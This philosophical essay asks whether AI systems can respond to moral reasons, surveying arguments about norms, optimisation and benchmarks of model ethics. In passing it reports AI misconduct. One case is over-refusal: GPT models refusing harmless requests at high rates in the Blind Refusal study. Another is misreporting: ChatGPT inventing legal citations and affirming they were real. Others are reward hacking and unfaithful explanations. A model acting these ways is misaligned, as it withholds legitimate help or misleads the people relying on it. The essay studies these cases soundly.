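Robert Brandom thinks reasons belong to a social practice he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. If you assert that Nadia is allergic to the drug, you commit yourself to what follows from it, and others may ask what entitles you to the claim. Each player keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements.

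*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this to language models. Their outputs enter the game, but people decide whether those outputs are correct or justified, and are responsible for using them. On this view, responding to reasons requires a certain standing as well as a certain capacity, and Fenoglio infers that no evidence about a model's behaviour could show that it has that standing. Becoming more capable doesn't bring a model closer to having it, just as getting better at arithmetic doesn't bring a club member closer to being the club's treasurer.

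In the Utrecht dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff reaches a similar conclusion from Wittgenstein's idea that our practices depend on a shared form of life. Graff argues that AI systems don't have moral reasons, and won't in the foreseeable future, because they don't share our form of life.

These views explain why we would blame the hospital, and not the pump, for an overdose. But being answerable to others isn't the same as being able to recognise a reason. Slave-owners might ignore everything their slaves say in their own defence, and so deny them any standing in the game of giving and asking for reasons. The slaves obviously still recognise reasons and act for them. A follower of Brandom can say that the owners *ought* to give them that standing, but the natural answer to why they ought to is that the slaves can already understand and respond to reasons.

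She could also say that the slaves have their standing among themselves. But then it isn't clear why a group of machines that challenged and corrected each other couldn't have a practice too. Fenoglio discusses language models that developed shared conventions by interacting, and denies that these are norms, because whether they count as norms depends on human oversight and evaluation. Human conventions don't seem to need another species' approval to count as norms, so we would have to explain the difference without assuming that machines can't have norms.

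Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in the game. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that the law already holds corporations, a kind of artificial agent, to norms. It can fine them or break them up without assuming that they have a unified mind or moral emotions. They only need to be able to pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and gain or lose by what they do. Chai and Railton think AI agents could learn such norms and apply them to their own conduct.

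Legal standing doesn't require a mind like ours, since corporations have it. But corporations consist of people, who already respond to reasons, so their example doesn't show that legal standing produces responsiveness to reasons. If a court fined a drug pump for an overdose, the fine wouldn't make the pump respond to reasons.

### Can an optimiser be governed by norms?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that norms can't govern a very common kind of AI system, however it seems to behave. The argument is mainly about language models trained with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, and a second program learns to predict their preferences and gives each answer a single number, called its reward. The developers then adjust the model so that its answers get higher rewards.

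Sarma thinks that a system governed by norms must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, and to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would bring greater benefits. For example, a pilot flying through a storm might find that her instruments contradict each other. An autopilot would go on calculating the best course from the readings, but the pilot breaks off because it isn't permissible to continue with contradictory instruments. According to Sarma, an optimiser can do neither. It converts everything it values into one number and always picks the option with the highest total, so if accuracy is worth 100 points, it will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction.

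This assumes that the model, when it runs, maximises the same thing that training maximised. But the program that assigns rewards normally plays no part after training. The model calculates a probability, not a reward, for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software picks one, often partly at random. Someone could still describe the model as maximising something, but any behaviour will fit some reward function, as with the mouse at the fork. And the game-playing agent that ran past the coin shows that rewards can shape a system's behaviour during training without making the system pursue them.

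Sarma makes the same point about people to explain why they aren't optimisers in the relevant sense. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures whose mechanisms work by their own logic rather than by always calculating how to leave more descendants. A trained network might escape the argument in the same way. Whether it contains something that stops it at a boundary depends on what training produced in that particular network, which we can't infer just from the fact that training used rewards.

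Some programs do maximise when they run, such as a chess program that searches for the best move. Even they can hold a constraint that they won't trade. Compare two ways of discouraging lies:

```
Penalty:      subtract 100 from the benefit of every lie,
              then choose the option with the highest score

Constraint:   discard every lie,
              then choose the option with the highest benefit;
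              if no options are left, stop
```

Suppose an honest answer has a benefit of 30 and a lie has a benefit of 131. If the program subtracts a penalty of 100 for lying, the lie still scores 31, so the program chooses it. If a constraint rules out lies altogether, the program gives the honest answer, and would do so even if the lie had a benefit of a million. Under that constraint, the program stops if every option is a lie.

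Sarma replies that such a constraint is external management, and that it shows the optimiser has no boundaries of its own. But the program includes both steps, and it is unclear why we should treat only the second as the real system. People also have parts that restrain other parts, and Sarma even attributes our ability to override reward signals to mechanisms in the front of the brain. Sarma also allows that when a system combines an optimiser with something else, it is an open design question whether the addition would be enough.

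Another option is to rank honesty strictly above every other value. Sarma objects that the system must at some point stop pursuing honesty and turn to its next value, and that this point shows how much weight it gives honesty. A strict ranking has no such point, because the lower values only break ties. But almost any answer carries some risk of misleading someone, and a program that minimised this risk before considering anything else might never say anything useful. Its designers would probably settle for an acceptable level of risk, as the pilot does whenever she takes off, and that would mean trading some honesty for other values.

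Sarma's strongest reply is that a constraint only covers the violations its designers listed, whereas a norm applies to cases nobody foresaw. The car dealer's program had this problem when its constraint allowed a message that was true but misleading. However, the difficulty is in recognising when a norm applies, and a system that didn't optimise at all would face it too.

Being governed by norms also probably does not always mean refusing to weigh them against other considerations. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across a road accident on the way. If you treat your promise as absolute and walk past the injured, you are responding to reasons badly. A few norms, such as the norm against torture, may be absolute, but most can give way to something more important.

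Sarma also points to actual failures, such as a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked it to check the decisions, and it answered that they were real. The system plainly should have stopped, but its failure to do so doesn't show that every system trained in this way must fail.

### What language models have shown

Recent experiments give some evidence about how well such systems can respond to reasons. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from *practical* competence, the disposition to act on them. He describes several studies from his own group and others, mostly about analytical competence.

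The first, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), used only twelve short cases. People and language models wrote down the morally relevant features of each case, the reasons those features gave, and an argument for a conclusion. Human judges who didn't know who had written what compared the answers in pairs, and rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the cases, the models did worse relative to the people. Lazar himself puts limited weight on these judgments, because the length and style of an answer often sway people. At most, the main result shows that the models' answers conformed to the reasons as the judges saw them.

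A larger study by his group used 1,000 cases, selected from over 4,000 that a program had generated. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, distractions or a chat transcript. Their lists stayed much the same, though a very small model did badly with the distractions. Tracking reasons means keeping the same answer when the reasons stay the same and changing it when they change. The study is evidence only of the first ability, and it doesn't show that the lists were correct.

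MoReBench, from researchers at New York University and the company Scale AI, comes closer to testing whether the answers are right. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases, and the best models met about 60–70% of them, weighted by importance. Lazar and Menghang Zhu objected that nobody knew how well people would do. They gave models the instructions that the philosophers had used to write the criteria, and the models' criteria scored as high as 89% against the philosophers'. So the models are good at working out what a sensible analysis should mention. But this doesn't show that they act for the reasons they list, just as writing an excellent essay on honesty doesn't show that a student is honest.

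*Blind Refusal* (2026), by Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar, tests both halves of tracking by giving models requests for help in getting round a rule. In some cases the rule is unjust, absurd or illegitimate and helping would harm nobody, so a model that tracks the reasons should help. In the control cases, it should clearly refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rates in both groups. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it tended to help. Claude and Gemini did noticeably better, although they also refused some requests they should have granted.

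Lazar attributes the GPT models' refusals to OpenAI's training, not to a lack of ability. If he is right, a model may be able to see that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help anyone get round it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it would be receptive to the reason to help but not reactive to it, rather like the addict.

*Incoherent Values*, by Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, tests how consistently models' preferences follow the strength of a reason. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. A ladder might run from curing one patient to curing a million. When asked directly, the models put the statements in the right order about 97% of the time. They then chose between each statement and each of 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. If curing more people is better, a model should choose the cure over a fixed alternative,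 such as saving a forest, more often as the number of patients rises.

GLM 4.5 Base, a text predictor without the further training that would make it an assistant, scored 10% for coherence, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. (Lazar describes the score as the proportion of cases that broke the pattern, but he treats higher scores as better, so it is presumably the proportion that kept to it.) This is evidence of tracking, but the tracking is patchy. A model can rank curing a thousand people above curing a hundred, yet choose the forest more often when the alternative is curing a thousand than when it is curing a hundred.

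These results bear on a disagreement about whether AI systems can pick out what matters. Graff argues that they lack the skill of seeing morally relevant features, and that we can therefore trust them to respond properly only in limited domains. Chai and Railton agree with Graff that no set of rules can fully capture this skill, but they think agents acquire it through practice, and they want research into what kind of training could develop it in AI agents.

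The written cases support Chai and Railton's view, since the models picked out the relevant features without following a list of rules. But Lazar concedes that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters. His group has therefore begun to test models on 190 video clips, which contain far more irrelevant detail, but it has no human results for comparison. Chai and Railton also say that present chatbots simulate traits such as supportiveness only in a shallow way.

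None of the studies shows that a model acts for a reason. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because its explanation may leave out what produced its answer. Sarma cites research by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which the framing of a question influenced models' answers, and the models then gave plausible arguments for those answers, as people also do. Fenoglio describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models about their own states. The models showed some awareness of what he had inserted, but very unreliably.

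Looking inside the models may be more informative. Sekatskaya describes work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who found an internal workspace in Claude models. The models use this workspace for problems that take several steps, and its contents help determine what they write. If researchers could show that a representation of Nadia's pain in such a workspace led a model to recommend a painkiller, that would be good evidence that her pain made a difference to the model's decision.

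This would still not settle why the model recommended it. The greedy nurse also represents Nadia's pain, and that representation leads her to give the dose. To tell her from a good nurse, we would have to take away the bonus and see whether she still gives the dose. With a language model, we could look for cases in which pleasing the user and helping her require different answers. Suppose Nadia asks whether her new symptoms are harmless and is clearly hoping for a yes. If the model tells her to call her doctor, pleasing her doesn't fully explain its answer, though it may only have learned that cautious medical answers get high ratings.
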